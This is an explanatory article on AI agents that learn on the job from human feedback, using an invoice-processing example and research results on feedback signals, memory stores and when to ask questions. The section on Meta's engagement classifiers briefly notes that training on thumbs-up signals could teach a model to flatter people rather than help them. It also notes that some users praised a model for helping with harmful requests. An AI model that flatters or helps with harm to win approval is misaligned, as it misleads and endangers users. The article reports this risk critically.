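# AI agents that learn on the job from human feedback

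## What it means for an agent to learn on the job

An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal, through software tools or a robot body. Developers usually train an agent, release it and leave it unchanged until the next version. An agent that learns on the job keeps changing during deployment, while it does real work. It learns largely from its human partners, the people who correct, rate or instruct it, or take over from it.

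Suppose an agent in an accounts department matches incoming invoices to purchase orders, and a clerk checks its work before the company pays. A packaging supplier bills 40 cartons at $12.50 each, plus $35 for delivery. The purchase order lists the cartons but no delivery charge, so the agent puts the invoice on hold. The clerk releases it, books the $35 to freight and types a comment saying that this supplier always bills delivery separately and that anything up to $50 is fine.

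The software now has to save something from this episode. It can save the comment in a memory store, a record of lessons outside the model that the agent can search while it works. Or it can save the whole episode as a training example and later use it to adjust the model. When the supplier's next invoice arrives with a $42 delivery charge, the agent approves it, and the clerk checks that invoice too.

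In this loop, the agent acts on a task, a person reacts, and the reaction leads to a stored change that the agent uses on the next task. The clerk would have to make the same correction every month if nothing were stored, and a badly stored change might lead the agent to apply the $50 allowance to suppliers who have no such arrangement.

### Some terms from machine learning

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. In current agents the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A model is frozen if its weights do not change during deployment. An agent with a frozen model can still learn, because a note such as the clerk's changes the model's input before the agent acts.

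In imitation learning, developers adjust the weights so that the policy becomes more likely to do what a person did in the same situation. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) defines the simplest version, behavioural cloning, as maximising the probability that the policy gives to the recorded actions. The clerk's booking of the $35 would be one such action.

Reinforcement learning instead uses a reward, a number that scores behaviour. Training makes high-scoring actions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The clerk would only have to press "right" or "wrong", which is quicker than redoing the booking. But pressing "wrong" for the held invoice would not show what the agent should have done with it.

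Many reinforcement learning methods need on-policy data, meaning data produced by the same version of the model that is being trained. They therefore need new data after each update, because the existing data came from an earlier version. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) gives the example of Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its makers release a new version, collect reactions to it and train again, in cycles of one and a half to two hours.

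Training on new data can also damage old abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A model uses the same weights for everything it does, so adjusting them for a new supplier may make it worse at handling an old one. This problem also occurs in factories, even without human feedback. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models at Bosch that predict maintenance needs from machine data, across 25 product configurations over five years. The models needed an update for each new configuration while earlier configurations stayed in production, and there was often too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain on it. Continual learning methods lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included ordinary retraining on new data and a separate model for each configuration.

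### A formal definition and a measure of success

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, give the loop a mathematical form. Just before task number t, the agent's state is a pair (θₜ₋₁, Mₜ₋₁), where θ stands for the weights and M for the persistent memory, including any saved notes or reusable skills. The agent carries out the task once and receives one piece of outside feedback. An update rule U then produces the next state:

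(θₜ, Mₜ) = U(θₜ₋₁, Mₜ₋₁, Hₜ)

Here Hₜ is the history of all tasks, attempts and feedback so far. The rule may change the memory, the weights, or both. By this definition, saving the clerk's comment counts as learning, just as retraining does.

To measure the benefit, Tan and colleagues compare the learning agent with a frozen copy of its starting state, which works through the same stream of T tasks. If uₜ is the usefulness of the result on task t, the average gain J is

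J = (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(learning agent) − uₜ(frozen copy)]

Both agents choose their actions partly at random, so strictly J is the expected value of this average. Suppose that each task is a week's batch of invoices and that u is the share of them handled correctly:

| Week | Frozen copy | Learning agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
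| 4 | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.95 | +0.25 |

The differences add up to 0.50, so J is 0.50 / 5 = 0.10, or ten more correct invoices in every hundred. The lead is 0.25 by the fifth week, but J averages over the whole period, including the second week, when the agent perhaps applied the delivery rule to the wrong supplier. In week 4 the learning agent's score fell from 0.85 to 0.70, but the frozen copy's score fell further, which suggests that the batch was hard rather than that the agent had got worse.

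The frozen copy also helps separate the agent's learning from its users' learning. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) paid online workers to play a card-collecting game with an agent that followed typed instructions. The workers pressed a positive or negative button as they watched the agent move. Over 11 rounds of deployment and retraining, the share of instructions that the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. The researchers then ran the original and final agents side by side, without telling the players which was which. The final agent scored 83.6%, while the unchanged original scored 70.4%, almost four points higher than in the first round. Players had adapted what they delegated and how they phrased it, which accounted for roughly a fifth of the improvement.

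A company that compares this year's error rate with last year's will credit the agent with improvements that came from the clerks' own learning. Tan and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments because a language model plays the user, but that also means the experiments cannot measure how much people adapt. J also does not subtract the time the clerk spends on corrections, which an employer would want to count.

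### How deployment differs from training beforehand

Before release, an agent can practise in what Tan and colleagues call a training gym, where it can attempt the same task many times and receive feedback on each attempt. In deployment, tasks come in the order of the user's work, and the user may judge one result and move on. An agent working for an accounts department, for example, can't process the same invoice eight different ways to find out which is best.

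An agent that learns on the job is also doing real work, so its early mistakes affect the people who use it. In a second experiment, Suhr and Artzi started one agent with about a quarter of the usual human demonstrations. Its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 64.2% in five rounds, but in the first round players rated only 2% of their games with it positively. Most accounts departments would stop using an agent that started this badly before it had time to improve.

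Feedback is also scarce, at least when nobody is paid to give it. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed a chatbot that Meta had opened to the American public. The chatbot sent about 2.8 million messages in a little over three months, and users marked fewer than 5% of them with a thumbs up or down. More than two thirds of users never rated anything. In the card game, by contrast, players reacted to about 63% of the agent's actions. They were watching every move, their score depended on the agent, and they knew that their feedback would train it. An accounts clerk would probably give feedback at a rate between these two, having a stake in the result but also other work to do.

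Learning on the job matters partly because developers can't teach an agent everything beforehand. They can teach it general bookkeeping, but not the rule about the packaging supplier, which may exist only in the clerk's head or in an email from three years ago. The clerk may not think to mention the rule until the agent breaks it. Another customer of the same software may have the opposite rule, and a renegotiated contract can make either one obsolete. The same problem arises with robots. Behdin and colleagues point out that friction, mass and inertia are hard to model precisely, and that a robot's behaviour drifts as its joints wear, so even a good simulation differs slightly from the robot on the factory floor.

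### Where the idea comes from

In 1991, a secretary began using a calendar assistant that learned a professor's scheduling habits. Training by human reward took a clear form in *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), which replaced the built-in reward in a learning problem with feedback from a person. The trainer watched the agent play Tetris and signalled approval or disapproval. The agent used these signals to build a model that predicted the trainer's reward for any move, then chose the move with the highest prediction. It considered only immediate reward, on the assumption that a human trainer has already thought about a move's consequences when judging it. By its third game the agent cleared about 66 lines, while most of the self-taught programs in the comparison were still playing at random. Human feedback made early learning faster but did not produce the highest final score, since some of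 those programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

Researchers next applied the idea to dialogue systems. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a chatbot that estimated from each reply how satisfied the other person was. If the estimate was high, it saved the reply as an example to imitate, and if it was low, it asked what it should have said instead. Training on the answers improved its later conversation. The people who talked to it were paid workers, whereas Meta's public chatbot, BlenderBot 3, relied on volunteers. In Meta's own evaluation, human judges rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3's responses as good after it was retrained on the volunteers' conversations and ratings, up from 85.3% before. Meta described the plan as continual learning, but the technical report *BlenderBot 3* (2022) explains that the model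 was trained in successive large batches and that the live version did not change as people talked to it. Suhr and Artzi's game agent also learned between rounds rather than during play. Also in 2022, Liu and colleagues applied the idea to robots. A person watched a robot arm at work and took control when it was about to fail, which supplied the data for its next round of training.

### The argument that learning should never stop

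Behdin and colleagues argue more generally that the best agents keep adjusting their policies when two conditions hold. The agent lacks the capacity, time or computing power to reach the best possible policy, and it still receives a trustworthy signal of how well it is doing. In their view, any policy such an agent might settle on will prove inadequate somewhere. They call the usual approach "train-then-fix", in which developers train a policy, freeze it on release and retrain it once performance has dropped too far. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a fixed policy, which was enough for a game whose rules never change.

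They name four ways in which the world can come to differ from what an agent learned before release, and all four could happen in the accounts department. The agent's own behaviour may change its surroundings, for instance if suppliers notice that small delivery charges now pass without question. Outside conditions may change, as when a tax rate rises. The goal may change, for example if a new finance director cares more about early-payment discounts than about clearing the queue. And some invoices will be of a kind nobody anticipated.

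The paper cites commercial systems as evidence. After online training, Cursor Tab showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft, the ride-hailing company, introduced a matching system in 2021 that updated itself from the results of its own decisions, and reported more than $30 million in additional yearly revenue. These are the companies' own figures. Both systems learn from enormous numbers of clicks and completed rides, whereas the invoice agent learns from one clerk who explains a rule.

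One objection is that companies already retrain their models regularly. Behdin and colleagues accept this as a legitimate form of learning, but say the important difference is whether people or the agent decide when and how to update. That concession narrows the claim a good deal. Cursor Tab, which gets a new version every couple of hours, looks more like very frequent retraining than an agent managing its own learning. Behdin and colleagues also leave open whether a frozen model could do the job by reading accumulated experience as part of its input, which is roughly what the clerk's saved comment provides.

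Another objection is that feedback may be rare, late or wrong. The paper limits its position to cases where feedback exists and can be trusted, which is a serious restriction for office work. A clerk who approves fifty invoices without opening them produces plenty of feedback, but almost none of it is informative.

The hardest disagreement is about safety. Developers can test a frozen policy at length before release and list its failures, whereas tests of a policy that changes every day soon go out of date. Behdin and colleagues answer that a frozen policy does not stay safe either, because the world changes until the policy fails or people step in. This is a good argument against leaving an agent untouched for years, but a weaker one against updating it on a schedule and testing it before each release. It also assumes that the agent's updates will usually be improvements. Behdin and colleagues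 are themselves cautious in their advice to practitioners, recommending continuous monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learning agent behaves unexpectedly.

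## What human feedback at work tells the agent

Suppose the accounts clerk finds the packaging supplier's invoice on hold and writes to the agent: "This shouldn't be on hold. Approve it and book the delivery to freight." The first sentence is evaluative feedback, a judgment of how good or bad the agent's action was. The second is directive feedback, an instruction about what the agent should do instead. Software could turn the evaluative part into a reward of −1 and the directive part into an example to imitate.

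If the software keeps only the −1, the agent might reject the next such invoice, or pay for the cartons and leave out the delivery. Keeping only the instruction loses the information that the hold was a mistake, because clerks also give instructions when nothing has gone wrong, for example to say which account to use when they hadn't said so before.

Some replies fall in between. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) distinguishes feedback that only marks a response as wrong, feedback that also identifies the mistake, and feedback that explains how to fix it. "This supplier bills delivery separately" would be the second kind, because it identifies the mistake but leaves the agent to work out the fix.

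### Silence and continued use

Often the clerk doesn't react at all. Software can record the lack of a reaction for every task, but the record doesn't show whether the clerk approved of the work or didn't look at it.

Product teams therefore search their logs for behaviour that reveals more. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this for a large Chinese AI assistant. Most of them work for Tencent, which makes such an assistant. They derived rules from what users did around the time they clicked "dislike". One rule marks a response as skimmed if the user's next message arrives within 30 seconds and within 0.15 seconds per unit of the response's length. If the unit is a character, the limit for a 100-character response is 15 seconds. Other rules look for complaints and for messages that closely resemble the previous one. A language model then checks each match.

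In 40,000 sessions, this process found 10,337 repeated requests, 4,773 rephrased ones and 756 skimmed responses. Users clicked "dislike" 65 times, so there were more than 230 repeats and rephrasings for every click.

A repeated request isn't always a complaint, since the user may want another version. Hong and colleagues also warn that people share responses they like as well as ones they want to complain about. A system that treats the end of complaints as success can also count failures as solved. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, over 83% of conversations ended immediately after the assistant handled the complaint badly.

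Continued use is just as ambiguous. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant that Google provides to its own programmers. Conversations with a negative tone lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. Programmers who kept talking to the assistant were often still trying to get it to do what they had asked.

### Outcome verdicts and ratings

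An outcome verdict shows only whether the finished work succeeded. It might come from the month-end reconciliation in accounting or from automated tests in programming. It can cover every task, but it may arrive weeks late and does not identify which step caused a failure.

A single verdict on a task can hide much of how the work went. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) collected 125,528 tasks that senior software engineers at Alibaba had worked on with a coding assistant, and used a language model to classify the results. The model classified 32.6% as full successes, 57.8% as partial successes, 8.6% as failures and the remaining 1.0% as abandoned by users. A yes-or-no verdict would have to count the partial successes as either successes or failures. Users also rejected an average of 7.6% of the assistant's steps in successful tasks and 60.8% in failed ones. If training applied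 the final verdict to every step, it would reward some steps that users had rejected and punish many that they had not rejected.

Users rate one response at a time, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. At Google, 372 programmers exchanged about 36,000 turns with the assistant in nine weeks and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give such ratings. It also cites earlier research suggesting that frequent requests for feedback make users less satisfied, so asking more often may not help.

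The few people who give ratings may not be typical, since they chose to do so. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives this caution with its figures for Anthropic's assistant Claude, whose ratings were 75.7% positive in October 2024 and 73.4% positive in November. Written replies from Alibaba's engineers were much more critical, with 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive. The products and users differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a company that counted only button presses could easily get too favourable a picture.

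A rating also leaves out the reason. If the clerk presses thumbs-down on the held invoice, they may be objecting to the hold, to the agent's long explanation or to the time it took.

### Edits of the agent's work

An edit shows what the person wanted in place of the agent's draft. Software can capture it by comparing the draft with the final version, so people give this feedback by doing their jobs. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method built on this idea at Tencent and applied to code completion, which suggests the next piece of code while a programmer types.

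When the tool makes a suggestion, Echo records the code immediately before and after the cursor as two anchors. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes one of the anchors, Echo takes the code between them as the final version. A language model trims this to the piece that the programmer needed at the time of the suggestion, and further checks remove faulty code and passwords. The completion model then learns to predict the final version from the surrounding code, which is a form of behavioural cloning.

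Echo learns from suggestions that programmers accepted, altered or ignored. It also learns when to make no suggestion from places where they wrote nothing. Too many of these empty examples made the model less likely to suggest anything, so for a training set of 50,000 examples the team chose to include one for every ten that contained code.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's own programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. These are the company's figures. The internal ones compare different months, so part of that increase may come from programmers getting used to the tool. Acceptance does not prove that the code was right.

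An edit also doesn't show why the person made it. Dong and colleagues note that the final code may be a compromise, such as a quick workaround, rather than the best solution. Similarly, a clerk might change a delivery charge's category to "miscellaneous" because the freight budget has run out, and an agent that copied the edit would learn a bad rule.

### Corrections and demonstrations

A spoken or written correction can explain why a change is needed as well as what to change. The clerk's comment that anything up to $50 is fine applies to future invoices, whereas an edit only changes the invoice on the screen. Software can take written corrections directly from the chat, but spoken ones usually have to be transcribed first.

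In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 chatbot conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. But much of this feedback doesn't explain how to fix the answer. Users may rephrase the request, say only that the answer is wrong, or ask for something that is missing.

A correction may also apply more narrowly than it appears to. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. An agent should remember this about that user, but shouldn't start giving everyone vegan recipes. They used a language model to sort real feedback, and it classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to all users who ask the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of these classifications.

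In a full demonstration, a person does the whole task while the software records it, including steps the person would not think to mention. Demonstrations take a lot of effort because the person gets no help from the agent, and many happen only after something has gone wrong, as when an operator takes over from a robot. Some of the Alibaba engineers who abandoned the assistant said they would do the work themselves, and a recording of that work would have been a demonstration. Demonstrations can mislead when the person knows something the recording does not show. If the clerk phones a supplier before approving an invoice, a recording of the screen shows only the approval.

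### From reactions to labels

Before training can use a written reply, something has to turn it into a label, such as positive, negative or neutral. The Qwen Team wrote detailed rules for this and had a language model apply them to 535,737 exchanges. These are some of the cases:

| User's reply | Situation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "This time it works" | Direct approval | Positive |
| A request to add a field to the assistant's data structure | The user builds on the result | Positive |
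| "Okay, next let's test Scenario B" | The user moves to a new task | Neutral |
| "Node 20 is installed" | The user answers the assistant's question | Neutral |
| A request to replace a feature the user had asked for | The user has had a change of mind | Neutral |
| "Did you forget to add the index?" | A complaint in the form of a question | Negative |
| A pasted error message | The error came from running the assistant's code | Negative |

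The rules are strictest about approval. "Okay" counts as positive only if the user then refers to the result or uses it. It is neutral on its own or before a new task or further instructions, as when a clerk writes "OK, next batch." New requests, background information and users' corrections of their own mistakes do not count as approval either.

The model must base the label on the user's words, which it has to cite, not on its own opinion of the work. If a message contains both praise and criticism, the label is normally negative. When the meaning is unclear, the model should lean towards neutral. Overall, 76.6% of replies were neutral.

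A separate field records whether the user's judgement was fair. In one example, a user says some code looks fine, although it contains a function that would never stop running. The label is positive, but the exchange must not be used as an example of good work. In another, a user blames the assistant for failing to read a file that a different program had locked. Training should give the resulting negative label little weight or leave it out.

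The model rated 98.9% of users' evaluations as reasonable. This figure depends on how accurately the model judges, and other tests give reason for caution. When Hong and colleagues tested how well 26 language models could predict whether users had been satisfied, the most accurate one identified 89.1% of the good interactions but only 61.5% of the bad ones. In the Google study, automatic labels for the tone of a message matched human labels in 75% of the cases checked.

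The Alibaba data also contain 9,253 cases in which a user rejected something, the assistant corrected it and the user accepted the correction. These cases are especially useful because each pairs a bad action with a better one, much as the clerk's reply does.

Another approach is to train a classifier that predicts how users will react to a response. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, did this at Meta for AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. This is a social product rather than workplace software, and its goal is to keep people engaged. The team tried classifiers for five reactions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a "love" emoji, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. Each classifier learned by minimising the loss

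L = −[s log σ(u(x, y)) + (1 − s) log(1 − σ(u(x, y)))]

Here x is the conversation so far, y is the response and u is the classifier's score. The function σ turns the score into a probability, and s is 1 if the user reacted in the given way and 0 otherwise. If the classifier gives a 90% chance that the user will continue and the user does, the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. If the user leaves, the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.30, so the loss is largest when the classifier is confident and wrong.

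Only the classifiers for continuing and for thumbs-up were consistent enough to use. Nie and colleagues judged them unsuitable as a direct reward, so they used them only as extra scores for choosing training examples. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the character's clarifying questions, so the classifier favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to give it at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, which could teach a model to please people rather than help them. The balance of positive and negative reactions varied by type of conversation, so a classifier could score well by recognising romantic role-play instead of judging the response. It could also rely on the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

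An accounts department could not adopt Meta's two signals unchanged, because a clerk who is still messaging the agent after ten minutes is probably having trouble with an invoice.

### Whether noisy feedback still helps

Studies disagree about how much models can learn from such feedback. Liu and colleagues found that rewarding responses that users had praised and discouraging those they had criticised could make a model worse. In one of their two collections of conversations, some users had praised the model for helping with harmful requests. The feedback detector also found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. The researchers then had a stronger model rewrite the criticised responses to address the users' complaints. Training on these rewrites improved answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

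Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the fault lies partly in how researchers measure improvement. They asked models to revise flawed responses with and without the user's feedback. In real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. They then asked another language model to choose the better revision in cases where only the one made with feedback had fixed the problem. It chose that revision only 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. An evaluation that relies on such a judge can therefore miss the benefit of feedback.

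The gains on real conversations are less certain than they look, because a language model judged whether a problem had been fixed, and its agreement with human checkers was weak (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Agreement was much better, at 0.81, on responses in which the researchers had planted the errors themselves. On those responses, feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. So models can use a specific and accurate correction, but it is harder to find such corrections among everything else that people type.

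The source of the feedback probably matters too. One of the collections that Liu and colleagues used came from a website where people test and compare chatbots. A clerk who is responsible for the accounts has less reason than those users to praise a bad answer.

### When the agent should ask before acting

An agent can also ask the clerk before it acts. This can prevent a mistake, but it takes up the clerk's time. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

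p × L > c

where p is the chance that its best guess is wrong, L is the cost of the error and c is the cost of the interruption. Suppose that a question normally costs $5 in lost time and concentration, and $15 during the rush at the end of the month:

| Invoice | p | L | p × L | c | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier adds a delivery charge | 0.20 | $60 | $12.00 | $5 | Ask |
| The same invoice at month-end | 0.20 | $60 | $12.00 | $15 | Act |
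| Known supplier adds a delivery charge | 0.04 | $60 | $2.40 | $5 | Act |
| Known supplier bills for a machine | 0.04 | $3,000 | $120.00 | $5 | Ask |

The agent is 96% sure about both invoices from the known supplier, but it should ask only about the one for the machine. Under a fixed rule, such as asking whenever confidence falls below 90%, it would not ask about either.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general formula, which also works when an answer leaves some doubt:

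VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

Here b stands for the agent's current beliefs and V(b) for the expected value of the best action given those beliefs. For each possible answer y to question q, the agent works out its new beliefs b_y and the value of the best action it could then take. It averages these values, weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtracts V(b). It asks only if the result is greater than c.

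In the new supplier example, suppose that wrongly holding a valid invoice costs $20. Approving now has an expected cost of 0.20 × $60 = $12, and holding has an expected cost of 0.80 × $20 = $16, so the agent's best guess is to approve. If the clerk answers from memory and is right nine times in ten, following the answer still has an expected cost of 0.20 × 0.10 × $60 + 0.80 × 0.10 × $20 = $2.80. Asking is therefore worth $12 − $2.80 = $9.20, and the agent should still ask.

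Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The researchers set how much each question and each error counted against the method, whereas an office would have to estimate this.

Asking is less useful if the person will check the work anyway. In the accounts department, the clerk reviews each invoice before payment, so a wrong entry may cost only $4 to fix. The expected loss for the new supplier is then 0.20 × $4 = $0.80, and the agent should act and let the clerk correct any mistake. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes later corrections in its calculation. Its agent often concluded that a question would add nothing when the user could easily correct its work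 afterward. In a household-planning test without such corrections, the agent satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Language models played the users in these tests and, unlike people, they do not get tired of checking.

How disruptive an interruption is also depends on when it comes. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) draws on older studies of people at work, which found that people need time to recover from badly timed interruptions and that these interruptions affect how well a task turns out. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. An agent that searches for the missing information itself leaves that person free to help with other tasks, while an agent that asks can work on something else until the answer arrives.

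Telling an agent that its user is busy can change its behaviour. In *LHAW* (2026), researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was an executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Each question improved the agent's results more when the researchers described the user's time as more valuable.

These calculations can undervalue a question when an agent learns, because they count only the current task. The expected loss on the known supplier's delivery charge is $2.40, which does not justify a $5 interruption. But if the supplier sends an invoice every month and nobody would otherwise notice the mistake, the expected loss over a year is $28.80. One question would then be well worth asking, provided that the agent saves the answer and the supplier's terms stay the same. For much the same reason, some personalised agents ask about a user's preferences before they start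 work.

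## Learning by writing lessons down while the model stays fixed

An agent with a frozen model can learn by writing lessons to its memory store, so a company can use this method even with a model it cannot retrain.

### From a correction to a stored rule

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, describe a memory system that works this way. It is called Spark, and all three work for The Memory Company, which makes it. If the accounts department used Spark, the packaging supplier's invoice would go through these steps:

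1. The agent finishes the task, which in this case means putting the invoice on hold because of the $35 delivery charge. It can't save anything while it works, so a confident mistake doesn't go straight into the store.
2. Feedback arrives, in this case the clerk's correction, which gives the right action and the $50 limit.
3. The agent reflects. The same model gets one more turn, in which it sees the whole episode, the feedback and a list of differences between what it did and what it should have done.
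4. It writes one lesson, with a title and a question that a future agent might type when searching for it.
5. Software checks the lesson. If the rule leaves out a decisive detail of the correction, such as an amount, the software rejects it and lists what is missing. Other filters remove harmful or worthless entries and combine duplicates.
6. The lesson goes into the store, where every agent connected to it can find it.
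7. In a later task, the agent searches the store with a description of the new case. Before any step with serious consequences, it must follow the rules it found or state why they don't apply.

The clerk's correction might produce this rule:

> WHEN the packaging supplier bills up to $50 for delivery that isn't on the purchase order, THEN approve the invoice and book the delivery charge to freight.

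If the clerk had only pressed "wrong", Spark would let the agent write just a warning, such as "WHEN the packaging supplier bills separately for delivery, do NOT put the invoice on hold."

The rule can also give the wrong result on a case that looks the same. Suppose the company later negotiates an order with delivery included in the price, and the supplier bills $45 for delivery anyway. The supplier and the amount fit the rule, and the charge isn't on the purchase order, so the agent approves an invoice that the clerk would have disputed. The clerk never mentioned such orders because none had come up.

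After a second correction, Spark's instructions tell the agent to replace the rule with one that has two branches. The agent approves the charge if the purchase order doesn't mention delivery, and holds the invoice if the order includes delivery in the price. Each branch must depend on something the agent can observe, and each action must come word for word from a verified case.

Other systems try to determine how widely a lesson applies before they store it. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a tool for coding agents that works out whether a correction concerns one task, one project or all of the user's work. It doesn't store instructions for a single task, and it keeps a rule inactive while the rule's meaning is unclear. Where possible, it turns the rule into a check that software runs as the agent works. In the accounts department, such a check could block any delivery charge above $50 even if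 the agent didn't find the rule.

*Decision Context* (2026) also treats deciding when to apply a correction as harder than storing it. Its system attaches a scope to each rule and shows the rule to the agent at the point of decision. On the developers' own benchmark, agents using this system complied with corrections 95% of the time, compared with 12–15% for memory systems designed to store facts and 34–49% for those designed to store procedures.

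### A test with bank customers

Tablan and colleagues tested Spark on the banking part of τ-bench, a public benchmark in which agents serve customers played by a language model. The agent had to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents, and it passed a task if the bank's database ended up in the correct state. The best published agents pass only about a quarter of the tasks.

One version of the agent had no memory but could search all the policy documents. A second could also use Spark, and received a verdict on the outcome after each task. A third received the verdict and, after a failure, the complete correct sequence of actions. Each version went through all 97 tasks four times, starting with an empty store. All three versions ran with Mistral Large, a model that companies can run on their own computers, and two of them also ran with Claude Sonnet 5.

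| Model and feedback | Average success | Success on all four trials | Tasks passed at least once | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 0.064 | 0.031 | 13 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Large, outcome verdicts | 0.103 | 0.031 | 16 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 0.170 | 0.031 | 32 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 0.248 | 0.115 | 40 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 0.397 | 0.165 | 62 | 0.83 |

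Average success is the share of all trials the agent passed, including those after it received feedback. In the first trial, the three Mistral versions performed similarly, passing 6, 5 and 9 tasks (in table order). By the fourth, the agent with verdicts passed 14 and the agent with corrections passed 23. Sonnet with corrections improved from 26 tasks to 48, while the agents without memory stayed about the same.

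Corrections helped most with the 84 tasks that Mistral never passed without memory. It passed 22 of them at least once with corrections, and five with verdicts. Some of these passes may be luck, since a second run without memory would probably also have passed a few of them.

Retention is the chance that an agent that has passed a task will pass it again in the next trial. Mistral's retention was 0.88 with verdicts and 0.65 with corrections, but these figures aren't directly comparable. An agent that gets only verdicts can save only the solutions it finds itself, and these are likely to be on easier tasks. Without memory, Mistral's retention was 0.61, because its few successes were concentrated on tasks it could pass repeatedly. Corrections therefore gave Mistral many new solutions but made it hardly more consistent. Sonnet's retention rose more clearly, from 0.70 to 0.83.

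The number of tasks Mistral passed in all four trials stayed at three in every version. Tablan and colleagues explain that a task counts only if the agent passes the first trial, before it has a lesson about that task. A task that it fails once and then passes three times therefore adds nothing to this measure, although it counts as 0.75 towards average success. But the agent with corrections passed nine tasks in the first trial and only three of those in all four, so the store also failed to make its early successes reliable. Sonnet improved on this measure, from 11 tasks to 16.

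The researchers then froze the stores built from corrections and let each model read the other's. With Sonnet's store, Mistral's average success was 0.289, higher than it had reached with its own store even in the fourth trial. With Mistral's store, Sonnet's average success rose from 0.248 to 0.314. Sonnet's store was more useful mainly because it covered more tasks. It came from a run that had solved 49 of the tasks Mistral never passed alone, while Mistral's run had solved only seven of those Sonnet never passed alone. With the borrowed store, each model passed about 31% of its trials on these tasks it had never passed alone. A company that changes models may therefore be able to keep its lessons.

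### Whether the agent was only looking up answers

The agent met every task four times, so it might simply have stored the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the store holds rules about situations. The agent has to recognise when a rule applies in a new conversation, where the customer may phrase things differently, and it never sees the customer's hidden instructions. They add that a different model could use the rules. They also regard occasional mistakes on look-alike cases as evidence that the agent isn't storing answers, since a stored answer wouldn't affect a task it didn't match.

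This reply shows that the agent did more than match identical text. But each correction gave the agent the right actions for a task it was about to see again, and the transfer test used the same tasks. When the agents reached the later tasks in the first round, the store already held lessons from most of the others, yet the agents did no better than those without memory. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which most tasks depend on their own rule. They acknowledge that they did not measure learning for new kinds of task. The result is most relevant to recurring work, such as a supplier's monthly invoice.

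*Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) provides evidence that written lessons can help with new cases. Its system turns corrections into small programs that work out facts about clinical trials, such as the type of main outcome. After the researchers simulated expert corrections for half of the trials, the system's accuracy on the other half, which it had never seen, rose from 84.1% to 90.5%.

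Tan and colleagues avoided repeating tasks in their experiments, although the tasks shared files and methods. They tested two methods that keep the model frozen, one that retrieves successful past cases as examples and one that turns feedback into reusable skills. Both improved less than the researchers' own method, which trains the model's weights.

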